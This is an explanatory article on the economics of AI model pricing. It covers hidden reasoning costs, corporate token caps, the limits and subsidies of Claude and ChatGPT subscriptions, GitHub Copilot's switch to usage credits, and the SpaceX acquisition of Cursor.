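*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, compared the cost of running eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, including competition maths, science questions, programming and work by agents. In 32 percent of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80 percent below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38 percent more to run on all the tasks, which means it used roughly seven times as many tokens.

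Most of the difference came from hidden reasoning and from the number of steps that agents took. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one competition maths problem by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens in total and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335. GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash's cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million. In that version, leaving out the cost of reasoning tokens removed 70 percent of the reversals.

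Chen and colleagues also ran some maths questions six times each. On average, the longest run of a question used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case it used 9.7 times as many. Even a perfect forecast of a question's average cost could therefore be far off for a single run.

A buyer who guessed the cheaper model by tossing a coin would be wrong half the time, compared with 32 percent when going by list price, so list prices do carry some information. Chen and colleagues defined the list price as the input price plus the output price, which is a crude summary when one model writes far more than another. Their most extreme reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, also depends heavily on the set-up, since they ran Haiku without its extended reasoning.

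More importantly, the study compared the cost of attempts, whether or not the answers were right. *The Price of Thinking* notes that the study analyses cost separately from quality and runs each model at only one reasoning setting. Dividing cost by success rate could undo some of the reversals if the model that reasoned longer was also right more often, and it could create others. So the study is strong evidence that list prices are a poor guide to the bill, but it doesn't show which model has the lowest cost per correct answer.

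### What buyers do about it

Some companies have limited spending. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber was limiting each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool. At current list prices, that would pay for about 680 of the twenty-call jobs on Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier, or about 30 each working day. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also capped staff use, and that Amazon has scrapped its usage leaderboard.

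Uber's limit seems softer than the word "cap" suggests. Medisetty says the company wanted to avoid strict caps, so engineers get alerts at 50, 80 and 100 percent of their expected spending and can move to a higher tier if a manager approves. An on-screen counter shows engineers the running cost of each session.

Other measures reduce the cost of the same work. Uber gives smaller jobs to cheaper models. When one agent divides a task among others, those agents run on a weaker model by default, while a stronger model plans the work and judges the results. To choose a model for reviewing code, Uber built a test from real code changes with known bugs, and found a model that caught bugs more accurately at a much lower cost per review. Uber also sets reasoning effort to medium by default, and caches text for an hour instead of five minutes because engineers often leave a session idle for more than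 five minutes.

Some of the largest savings came from cutting text the model didn't need to read. With over 100 tools installed, their descriptions added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of a session, and the agent resent them on every turn. Uber now lets the agent look up a tool when it needs one. In another test, an agent used 1.4 million tokens to fetch 50 rows of a wide database table in the usual way, because the raw results went into its context. When a short script fetched the rows and returned only a summary, the same query used 900 tokens.

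As a buyer of tokens, Uber keeps all of these savings, but it also had to do the engineering.

Uber has started to measure cost per task for agents that run without an engineer at the keyboard. It tracks the cost per accepted code change, per review and per alert handled, along with measures of quality such as how often engineers have to undo a change. Cost per task still doesn't show whether the task was worth doing. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that it was very hard to connect the rise in AI use with more useful features for customers, and that the link was "not there yet".

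### What a cap can cost

A monthly cap cuts off the heaviest users first, and some of them may be getting the most from the tools. According to the InternetUA summary, Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering work, found that the developers who use AI most are twice as productive and use ten times the resources. Counting only tokens, their work looks five times as expensive as everybody else's for the same output.

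The comparison changes when it includes salaries. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month, uses $300 of tokens and finishes ten tasks, for a total cost of $1,530 per task. A colleague on the same salary uses $3,000 of tokens and finishes twenty, at $900 per task. Halving the colleague's tokens would save $1,500, but the company would lose money overall if it meant losing more than about two tasks.

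The Jellyfish figures don't prove that heavy use causes the extra output, since better engineers may use the tools more. More output also doesn't always mean more value. The same summary mentions a survey by another company, Faros AI, which found that programmers' productivity and the number of errors in their code had both risen. If the extra tasks create more repair work, the cap looks more sensible.

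A limit on each run would probably do less harm than a limit on each person. The Bai study found that the most expensive runs of a problem succeeded no more often than moderately expensive ones, so stopping an agent that has spent several times the usual amount should lose little. The limit would have to be generous, because hard problems need more tokens, and neither the experts nor the models in the study predicted well which problems those would be.

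## ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions: flat fees and subsidised use

For a fixed monthly fee, a developer working alone can use the kind of coding agent that emptied Uber's budget, and often gets far more tokens for the money than a company paying list prices. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, priced 30 days of his own use. He pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each, and his agents used tokens that would have cost about $1,200 at Anthropic and $980 at OpenAI through the API. These prices don't show whether the companies lost money on him, because that depends on what it cost them to serve the tokens.

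### What the monthly fee buys

Anthropic sells three paid plans to individuals:

| | Pro | Max | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $20 | $100 | $200 |
| Limit every five hours | 1x | 5x | none for verified accounts |
| Limit every week | 1x | 5x | 10x |
| Fable, the most expensive model | only by paying extra | up to half the weekly limit | up to half the weekly limit |
| API credits included each month | none | $100 | $200 |

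The limits are multiples of Pro's allowance, so a buyer can't work out from them how many tokens any plan provides. OpenAI sells individual ChatGPT plans at the same three prices, plus one at $500.

Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain how the companies measure subscribers' usage. The monthly fee buys a hidden number of credits, and the subscriber sees only a meter that runs from 0 to 100 percent. Each model uses credits at its own rates, with separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output. The companies don't have to base these rates on list prices and can change them without telling anyone.

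The choice of model can therefore greatly affect how much use a plan allows. Earlier in 2026, Desktop Commander, a software project that compares AI plans, measured about 388 million tokens a week on Anthropic's $200 plan with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 248 million with the more capable Opus 4.7.

The weekly limit caps how much a subscriber can cost in total. The five-hour limit spreads that cost out, because it stops a subscriber from using a whole week's allowance in one afternoon when the chips are full. Until 30 October 2026, Ultra was called Max 20x. 梦瑶 (2026) points out in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封* that the 20 applied only to the five-hour limit, and that the weekly allowance was ten times Pro's. Someone who used the full allowance every week therefore got no bulk discount, paying ten times Pro's price for ten times the use.

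Chatting on the website and coding with Claude Code count towards the same usage limit, according to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026). A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait for it to reset or pay for extra use. The company therefore bears the risk of heavy use only up to the limit, after which the subscriber bears it.

### How SemiAnalysis measured the allowances

SemiAnalysis published its first estimates in June 2026. Its staff bought every plan the two companies sold, gave each one long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limit, and worked out what the tokens would have cost at API prices. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, the rule of thumb had been that a $200 plan could yield about $2,000 of use. SemiAnalysis found that the $200 Claude plan could yield about $8,000 of use a month, and the $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000.

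These figures are upper limits for one kind of work. For the October analysis, Megalaa and colleagues measured each type of token separately by sending repeated requests designed to use a lot of one type and very little of the others, then checking how far the meter moved.

As an invented example, suppose that writing 500,000 output tokens moves the weekly meter by 4 points. The full allowance is then 12.5 million output tokens, worth $500 at $40 per million. If rereading 200 million cached tokens also moves the meter by 4 points, the full allowance is 5 billion cached tokens, worth $1,000 at 20 cents per million. The same plan would then be worth twice as much to someone whose agent mostly rereads old text. Megalaa and colleagues conclude that a plan's dollar value depends on the model and the kind of work.

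Small tests of a plan's limit can be badly wrong because the usage meter moves only in whole points. Desktop Commander first estimated that the $20 ChatGPT plan allowed 13 million tokens a week, apparently by extrapolating from a single step of the meter. When it measured several steps, it got about 190 million. Running a plan until it is exhausted, as SemiAnalysis did in June, avoids this problem but measures the limit for only one mix of tokens.

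### List price is not the seller's cost

TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) makes a common mistake in its headline. The $14,000 is the list price of the tokens, not what OpenAI spends to serve them. The average use at which a plan breaks even is:

break-even use = monthly fee ÷ (allowance at list price × serving cost as a share of list price)

If serving costs 40 percent of list price, a subscriber who uses up an $8,000 allowance costs Anthropic $3,200. A $200 plan then breaks even if its subscribers use 6.25 percent of their allowance on average. The result depends heavily on the serving cost, which outsiders can only estimate:

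| Serving cost as a share of list price | Cost of a full $8,000 allowance | Break-even use | Cost of a full $14,000 allowance | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,200 | 16.7% | $2,100 | 9.5% |
| 25% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 40% | $3,200 | 6.25% | $5,600 | 3.6% |

TechSpot reported SemiAnalysis's June break-even figures as 10 percent for Anthropic's $200 plan and 5.7 percent for OpenAI's. Both match a serving cost of 25 percent of list price. On that assumption, Willison's usage cost Anthropic about $300 and OpenAI about $245, while he paid each company $100. Their combined subsidy was therefore about $345, compared with $1,980 at list prices.

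List price is a fair measure of what a subscriber costs the seller only when the chips are fully used and the seller has to turn away a customer who would have paid that price. This probably happened some of the time in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it spent $5 billion on short-term supply. But agents also run overnight, when chips may be idle, and many subscribers would not have paid list price for the same tokens.

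### Why flat fees attract heavy users

People know roughly how much they will use a service before they choose how to pay for it. Suppose 100 people subscribe to a $100 plan. Eighty are light users who cost $15 each to serve, and twenty are heavy users who cost $400 each. The seller takes in $10,000 and spends $9,200. Each light user is paying $100 for tokens that would cost about $60 through the API. If half of them switch to the API or a cheaper plan, the seller takes in $6,000 and spends $8,600. To break even, it would have to charge about $143, which would drive away more of the light users.

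Economists call this adverse selection, and it also affects insurance, where the people most eager to buy are often those most likely to claim. Offering several plans helps, because light users can pay $20 instead of leaving. But it also concentrates heavy users on the $200 plans, since few people pay that much unless they have reached the limit of the $100 plan. In June, the $200 plans also became unprofitable at the lowest level of use. SemiAnalysis put break-even use on the $20 and $100 plans at about 20 percent for Claude and 11.4 percent for ChatGPT, and at half those levels on the $200 plans.

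A flat fee also changes how people use the service. Until subscribers reach their limit, another request costs them nothing, so it makes sense to give the agent jobs that are worth only a few cents. Unused allowance expires at the end of the week, which is another reason to use it up.

When people mainly chatted with AI models, their own time limited how much they could cost the provider. Someone reading Claude Fable 5.2's answers at 250 words a minute, for eight hours every working day, would get through about 160,000 output tokens a day. Ignoring input and hidden reasoning, that comes to about $140 a month at list price, or $35 if serving the model costs a quarter of list price. Few people would read that much. Office workers who don't write code average less than $75 a month on Anthropic's enterprise plans, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts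 cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At a quarter of list price, that use would cost under $19 a month to serve, so a $20 plan could just about cover it.

Agents removed that limit because nobody has to read what they write. In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a notice from Anthropic announcing weekly limits for its subscribers. Anthropic said some were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan. If that usage was worth $20,000 at list price and cost a quarter of that to serve, the company spent $5,000 on that subscriber. To cover the loss, it would have needed 27 others on the same plan who each cost $20 to serve. Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

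The same thing happened with business customers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* reports that Anthropic used to charge companies $40 or $200 a month per employee. This worked only if most employees used a small part of what their company had paid for, but scripts and automated agents could use far more than any employee. Anthropic now charges $10 or $20 a month for access and bills for tokens on top.

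### OpenClaw and the $200 plans

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool that many subscribers ran on their Claude accounts. Subscribers could still use it, but had to pay by the token. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*).

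Claude Code subscribers can run agents all day too, so heavy use alone doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out outside tools. Cherny also said that capacity was limited and that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Anthropic controls how its own tool uses the model, while an outside tool that made poor use of caching could cost several times as much to serve for the same work. Anthropic also gains less from subsidising use through someone else's tool, because the subscriber can easily switch that tool to another model.

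Anthropic now includes API credits equal to the monthly fee in its Max and Ultra plans, which probably addresses the same problem. Subscribers can spend the credits through other companies' programs, but the credits have a fixed dollar value, so an agent that never stops can't run up an unlimited bill.

OpenAI tightened its limits too. It had advertised the $200 plan as giving 20 times the usage of the $20 plan. By early October, according to Megalaa and colleagues, it had halved the allowance on the $200 plan and removed all such comparisons from its pricing page, which left subscribers without even a relative measure of what they were buying.

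The ranking of the two companies also reversed. In June, the ChatGPT plan was worth $6,000 more than the Claude plan at list price. By October, Megalaa and colleagues valued Anthropic's subscriptions at more than five times OpenAI's. OpenAI's cut explains only part of the change, since halving the ChatGPT plan's $14,000 gives $7,000, close to the Claude plan's $8,000. The rest must come from new models, different credit rates, changed list prices or a different mix of tokens. A list price cut alone would lower a plan's measured value even if subscribers could do as much work as before.

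Both companies then loosened their limits. At the end of October, OpenAI doubled the allowances on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). If nothing else had changed, this returned the $200 plan to its allowance before the cut. A day later, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that prices and weekly allowances stayed the same, so Anthropic's heaviest users had more freedom over when to use their tokens but got no more of them.

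SemiAnalysis's October ranking is therefore out of date. With OpenAI's allowances doubled, Anthropic's lead would have fallen by about half.

### Do subscriptions lose money overall?

Megalaa and colleagues estimated that subscriptions bring in 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40 percent of its inference computing. On those figures, the company earns six times as much per unit of computing from other customers, mainly through the API, as it does from subscribers. This difference doesn't show that subscriptions cost more to serve than they bring in.

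Of every $100 in revenue, Anthropic gets $10 from subscriptions. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $15 of every $100 on serving, if the figures in its prospectus are complete. Subscribers' 40 percent share of that is $6, which would leave a profit of $4 on subscriptions. A SemiAnalysis estimate, described by the economist Brad DeLong, puts Anthropic's gross margin lower, at a little over 70 percent, up from about 38 percent a year earlier. At exactly 70 percent, serving would cost $30, subscribers' share would be $12, and subscriptions would lose $2. Subscriptions would break even at a gross margin of 75 percent.

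The estimate of subscription revenue matters just as much. According to *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (Fireside Alpha, 2026), SemiAnalysis analysts estimated in July that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from its API, which leaves up to 20 percent for subscriptions. If that share were 20 percent, subscriptions would cover their serving costs at any gross margin above 50 percent. Anthropic certainly subsidises some subscribers, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it subsidises them as a group.

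OpenAI depends more on subscriptions than Anthropic does, and it also had 900 million free users in July, according to Fireside Alpha.

### Where the large losses come from

The two companies' reported losses are much too large for subsidised subscriptions to explain. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 58 percent of revenue. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing and about $2 billion of non-cash costs from matching charitable donations.

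Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, points out that dividing revenue by computing costs doesn't give a gross margin, because those costs also cover developing new models. If subscriptions lost $2 for every $100 of revenue, as in the less favourable case above, the loss would be about $340 million in the quarter, compared with a computing bill of nearly $10 billion.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94 billion of that came from changes in the recorded value of notes and similar instruments it had issued to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the notes rose in value on paper because the company's shares did. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

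OpenAI's operating loss was much larger relative to its size. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If the 30 percent gross margin that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for late 2025 applied to the whole year, OpenAI spent about $9 billion on serving its models, nearly half of it for free users. Without that cost, it would still have lost about $12 billion because of research, training, staff and other expenses.

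Higher subscription prices could therefore have covered only a small part of OpenAI's loss. The company spends mainly on future models, and whether that spending pays off depends on what it can charge for them.

### Why sell below cost, and whether it can last

Subscriptions can be cheap advertising. Suppose ten developers each cost a company $200 a month more than they pay. After six months, it has lost $12,000. If one of them persuades an employer to spend $5,000 a month through the API, at a gross margin of 60 percent, the company earns the money back in four months. According to Sacra, about 11,900 large customers brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, while some 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. But subscriptions recover their losses this way only if the employer wouldn't have bought Claude anyway, and these figures don't measure how often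 that is true.

Megalaa and colleagues give the best evidence that generous limits win customers. They credit part of a recent surge in the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the goodwill OpenAI earned by repeatedly resetting subscribers' usage limits early. They add that the pressure forced Anthropic to back down several times from plans to make its own subscriptions less generous. But if developers moved to Codex for better limits, they could leave it for the same reason, which weakens the argument that subsidies build lasting habits.

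Subscribers may provide training data as well as a fee. Anthropic can train models on conversations from its individual plans unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on those from business plans. Coding sessions, in which an agent tries something and the user corrects it, are probably useful for training, though nobody outside the company can say how much they are worth.

The subsidy may not last, mainly because agents keep using more tokens. Under a flat fee, the seller pays for the kind of growth in use that raised Uber's bill, and Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that the cost of serving subscriptions has risen steadily. Tangermann cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI companies will need close to $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2029 to pay for their data centres. He also quotes Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia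 Tech, who thinks the companies can absorb the costs only while investors keep supplying money.

Gartner's argument is about the whole industry's spending on data centres, so it would apply even if every subscription made a profit. Riedl's condition also holds for now, at least for Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

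The sellers can reduce the subsidy at any time without changing the fee. They can raise the credits charged for each token, lower the weekly limit or keep the newest model out of the cheaper plans, as Anthropic already does by charging Pro subscribers extra for Fable. An unlimited plan at these prices would surely collapse, but one with an adjustable limit can last as long as subscribers tolerate the changes. Competition currently affects these limits more than cost does, which is why both companies loosened them in October.

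Rijo reported that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, a task costs customers about 40 percent less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Subscribers automatically get whatever part of that saving comes from using fewer tokens, but they get the rest only if Anthropic also lowers its credit rates.

Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to be flexible with flat-fee subscribers because they pay the cost of serving the models, not the list price. A company that resells their models has to buy the tokens, so the same heavy user costs it several times as much. GitHub, one such reseller, has moved its coding assistant, Copilot, away from flat fees.

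## GitHub Copilot and Cursor: reselling models inside a finished product

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs the website where many of the world's programmers store their code. Its coding assistant, Copilot, suggests code as a programmer types, answers questions about a project, and runs agents that make changes over many steps. Customers can choose between models from several companies, and in 2026 GitHub added Claude Opus 5.5 and three GPT-6 models. GitHub pays for the tokens its customers use, but for years it charged customers a fixed fee.

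### From flat seats to counted requests

GitHub began selling Copilot to individuals in 2022 for $10 a month, with no limit on use. Companies later paid $19 a month per employee. Early Copilot mostly finished lines of code, so typing speed limited how much anyone could use it. Yet the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that GitHub had been losing more than $20 a month on the average individual user. That figure came from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence.

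In June 2025, GitHub started counting "premium requests". A Business seat included 300 a month, and extra ones cost four cents each. Each instruction to the assistant counted as one request, multiplied by a number that depended on the model, so expensive models used up the allowance faster. But on the same model, a question that took ten seconds to answer used as many requests as an agent that ran for hours.

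By April 2026, GitHub (2026) was calling this arrangement "no longer sustainable". Agents had become the normal way to use Copilot, and GitHub had absorbed much of the rising inference cost. On 1 June, it replaced premium requests with AI Credits, which customers spend according to the tokens they use. Each credit is worth one cent (Foley, 2026), and GitHub deducts credits at each model's published API rates.

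### What a $19 seat buys

A Business seat still costs $19 a month, and now includes $19 of credits, or 1,900. Suppose an engineer starts a long agent session of 100 calls. The context begins at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call, and the agent writes 1,000 tokens each time. If caching works throughout, the session costs:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New input (218,000 tokens) | $1.09 | $0.54 |
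| Repeated input (11,682,000 tokens) | $2.34 | $1.17 |
| Output (100,000 tokens) | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $5.43 | $2.71 |
| Sessions covered by $19 | 3.5 | 7 |

A quick question to Opus 5.5, with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, costs about two cents. The long session costs roughly 250 times as much.

Under the old system, 300 premium requests would have covered 100 of these sessions if the model had a multiplier of three. The tokens for those 100 sessions would cost $543 at today's list prices. Few employees would have used Copilot that heavily, but GitHub had no protection against those who did.

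Reports of actual bills are patchy. *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026* (Chen, 2026) says that heavy users of agents were paying $150 to $250 a month on top of their subscriptions, but doesn't explain where these numbers come from. The figures are plausible, because one or two of the Opus sessions above each working day would cost about that much. A second article, *GitHub Copilot Billing Shifts to Consumption After Sept 1* (Chen, 2026), says a single heavy run can use up a month's credits. With the pattern of use above, that would take about 235 calls to Opus 5.5 if the agent never trimmed its history.

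GitHub softened the change by giving Business seats $30 of credits a month from June to August. The allowance fell to $19 on 1 September, as GitHub had announced in April. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) gives the example of an employee who used $24 of credits in August. The same use in September exceeds the allowance by $5, so a company's bill can rise even if prices and usage stay the same.

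Companies can pool their credits, which helps a lot when use is uneven. Suppose eight of ten employees use $8 each and the other two use $60 each. Their total of $184 is within the $190 pool. With separate allowances of $19, the two heavy users would have exceeded theirs by $82 in total, while most of the other employees' credits would have gone unused. Pooling therefore leaves GitHub with fewer of the unused allowances that make flat fees profitable.

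When the pool runs out, an administrator decides whether to pay for more at published rates or stop. Under the old system, people who ran out could switch to a cheaper model, but GitHub has removed that option. Suggestions that appear as the programmer types are still unlimited, so a team that mainly uses those may see no change in its bill.

### What GitHub still decides

Credits follow published API rates, so a customer can check them against the model companies' price lists. Claude and ChatGPT subscribers cannot do this with their hidden credits. If Anthropic cuts the price of Opus, a Copilot credit buys more of it.

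GitHub still influences how many tokens people use, because it sets the defaults. Copilot can review code changes at different levels of effort, and GitHub (2026) moved the default from "Lite" to "Balanced" on 28 September, four weeks after the allowances shrank. Customers now pay for the extra effort through credits, whereas GitHub paid for it under premium requests. Reviews also use paid minutes on GitHub's servers. A deeper review may well be worth the money, and customers could keep the old setting.

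When an employee with a Copilot licence requests a code review from Copilot, it uses that employee's quota by default, so an engineer could run out of credits by having more code checked. GitHub announced in October that organisations could pay for reviews centrally instead (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

GitHub has also become more careful about whom it sells to. In April, citing reliability, it paused new Business purchases by customers who sign up online, and in June it was still not accepting new individual subscribers. When it reopened Business sign-ups in September, it required payment for each seat before the user got access and checked accounts more strictly. Ordinary software companies rarely turn away paying customers, but a reseller of tokens can lose money on a new one, especially one who runs up a large bill and doesn't pay.

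On 28 October, GitHub went further by including Copilot in the GitHub Enterprise licence and metering all its use. A company on those terms has no reason to pay for an employee who never opens Copilot, and GitHub no longer covers the cost of one who uses it all day.

### Why a flat fee is riskier for a reseller

Any flat fee attracts heavy users, but they cost a reseller much more than they cost a model company. Suppose an engineer on a $19 flat plan runs one of the Opus sessions above on each of 21 working days. The tokens cost $114 at list price. If Anthropic's serving cost is a quarter of list price, it spends about $29 and loses $10 on that engineer. A reseller that gets a 20 percent discount on its tokens pays $91 and loses $72.

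The reseller needs many more light users than the model company does to cover its loss on each heavy user. If a light user consumes $5 of tokens at list price, the reseller makes $14 on a $19 seat and needs about five light users for every heavy one. The model company makes almost $18 on the same seat and needs only one light user for every two heavy ones.

Credits remove most of this risk but limit the reseller's profit. If an employee uses all $19 of credits and GitHub gets the same 20 percent discount, GitHub keeps $3.80, a gross margin of 20 percent before the cost of running Copilot itself. If the employee uses only 60 percent of the credits, the margin is 52 percent. GitHub doesn't publish what it pays for models, but it probably pays well below list price for some, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres.

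A programmer could pay the same API rates without GitHub. The subscription adds the product around the model, including unlimited suggestions, spending controls and a close connection to where the code is stored. Because a $19 seat includes $19 of credits, GitHub in effect charges nothing for these features and earns its money from discounts, unused credits and the rest of its business. Microsoft can afford that more easily than a start-up whose only product is a coding tool.

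### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, made by the start-up Anysphere. Like Copilot, it let programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and it had to deal with the cost of long requests a year before GitHub did. In June 2025, it replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 monthly plan with $20 of use at API prices. Cursor later estimated that this would buy a typical user about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, less than half the previous number.

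Many subscribers hadn't understood the change, and some got unexpected charges. In early July, Cursor apologised for explaining it badly and offered refunds. Cursor made the change for the same reason as GitHub, but GitHub gave its customers five weeks' notice and a preview of their bills. Cursor's subscribers also complained about getting less for the same $20, which better notice would not have solved.

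Cursor had a bigger problem with Anthropic, because it had to buy Claude tokens from the company while competing with Claude Code. According to The Information, Claude Code's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) grew from $1 billion in December 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026.

Economists call this a margin squeeze when the supplier's own retail price leaves the companies it supplies too little room to profit. Suppose Cursor had matched Anthropic's $200 plan, which included $8,000 of use a month at list price, and had bought the tokens at a 20 percent discount. A subscriber who used the full allowance would have cost Cursor $6,400 a month, compared with about $2,000 for Anthropic. Cursor would have broken even only if subscribers used about 3 percent of their allowance on average, compared with 10 percent for Anthropic. The investor Tunguz (2026) also argued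 that Cursor's dependence on suppliers with rival products put pressure on its margins.

Despite the squeeze, Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to about $4 billion in June 2026. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), citing SpaceX's financial filing, reports revenue of $608 million between 14 August, when SpaceX bought the company, and the end of September. That is equivalent to $4.6 billion a year.

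A reseller's revenue includes money that it passes on to its suppliers, so these figures overstate Cursor's size relative to a model company. If Cursor's gross margin were 20 percent, it would have kept about $122 million of the $608 million. A model company with a 70 percent margin would keep the same amount from $174 million of revenue. Cursor's margin matters more than its growth in judging whether it could have stayed independent, but it can't be worked out from the public revenue figures.

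### SpaceX buys Cursor, and OpenAI threatens to leave

SpaceX had its own model, having absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, but it was losing users. By Tunguz's figures, weekly use of xAI's Grok models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, fell from almost 6 trillion tokens in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April. Cursor had the users, but it didn't control the leading models they wanted. In April, SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion to keep working with it.

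SpaceX chose to buy Cursor and paid in shares. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports an accounting price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in shares awarded to employees and tied to their future work. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. The editor kept its third-party models, and Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, who now works for SpaceX, promised to keep offering a choice. Ehsan points out that developers had chosen Cursor partly for its neutrality, so the Grok name might worry them.

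Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them.

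The violation concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a coding tool makes this risk worse because Cursor receives many of OpenAI's answers to difficult programming tasks, which would be useful for training Grok. IDC also says nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

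Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, but many developers found this hard to believe. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that, hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing for Claude in Cursor.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now carries the whole GPT-6 family, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models' answers. OpenAI seems to have found terms that dealt with its stated worry, which suggests that distillation was a real concern and not merely an excuse to hurt a competitor.

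Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it restricted Windsurf, another coding tool, from using Claude after OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. That purchase later fell through. IDC thinks Anthropic treated Cursor differently because it needs the computing capacity that SpaceX provides. IDC is guessing at the motive, but the guess is plausible given how short of computing capacity Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026.

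### What a supplier gains by competing with its customers

A model company that sells its own coding tool can collect the whole price of the product instead of just the price of the tokens. Whether this is more profitable depends on how heavily the customer uses it. Suppose again that a reseller gets a 20 percent discount and that serving costs a quarter of list price:

| How a developer gets the model | Supplier receives | Serving cost | Supplier keeps |
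|---|---|---|---|
| Through a reseller, using $100 of tokens at list price | $80 | $25 | $55 |
| With their own API key, using $100 | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| On the supplier's $100 subscription, using $100 | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| On the supplier's $100 subscription, using $300 | $100 | $75 | $25 |

Winning a customer from a reseller therefore earns the supplier more than selling tokens to the reseller only if the customer then uses less than $180 of tokens a month. A subscription with generous limits can easily encourage use above that level, as the SemiAnalysis estimates showed.

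Cutting off a reseller is a bigger gamble. In this example, the supplier earns $75 instead of $55 from each developer who follows it, either to its own product or by buying tokens directly. It needs at least 73 percent of developers to follow to break even, which seems unlikely when they can choose a competing model from the same menu. IDC says OpenAI was willing to give up revenue because it valued control over how its best models reach developers. That control would also have helped Codex by removing a leading rival tool that offered the same models.

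Owning the product also has indirect benefits. The supplier can train a model to work well with a particular tool and design the tool around that model's strengths and weaknesses. It can also make sure that caching works. Without caching, the Opus session above would cost $49.60.

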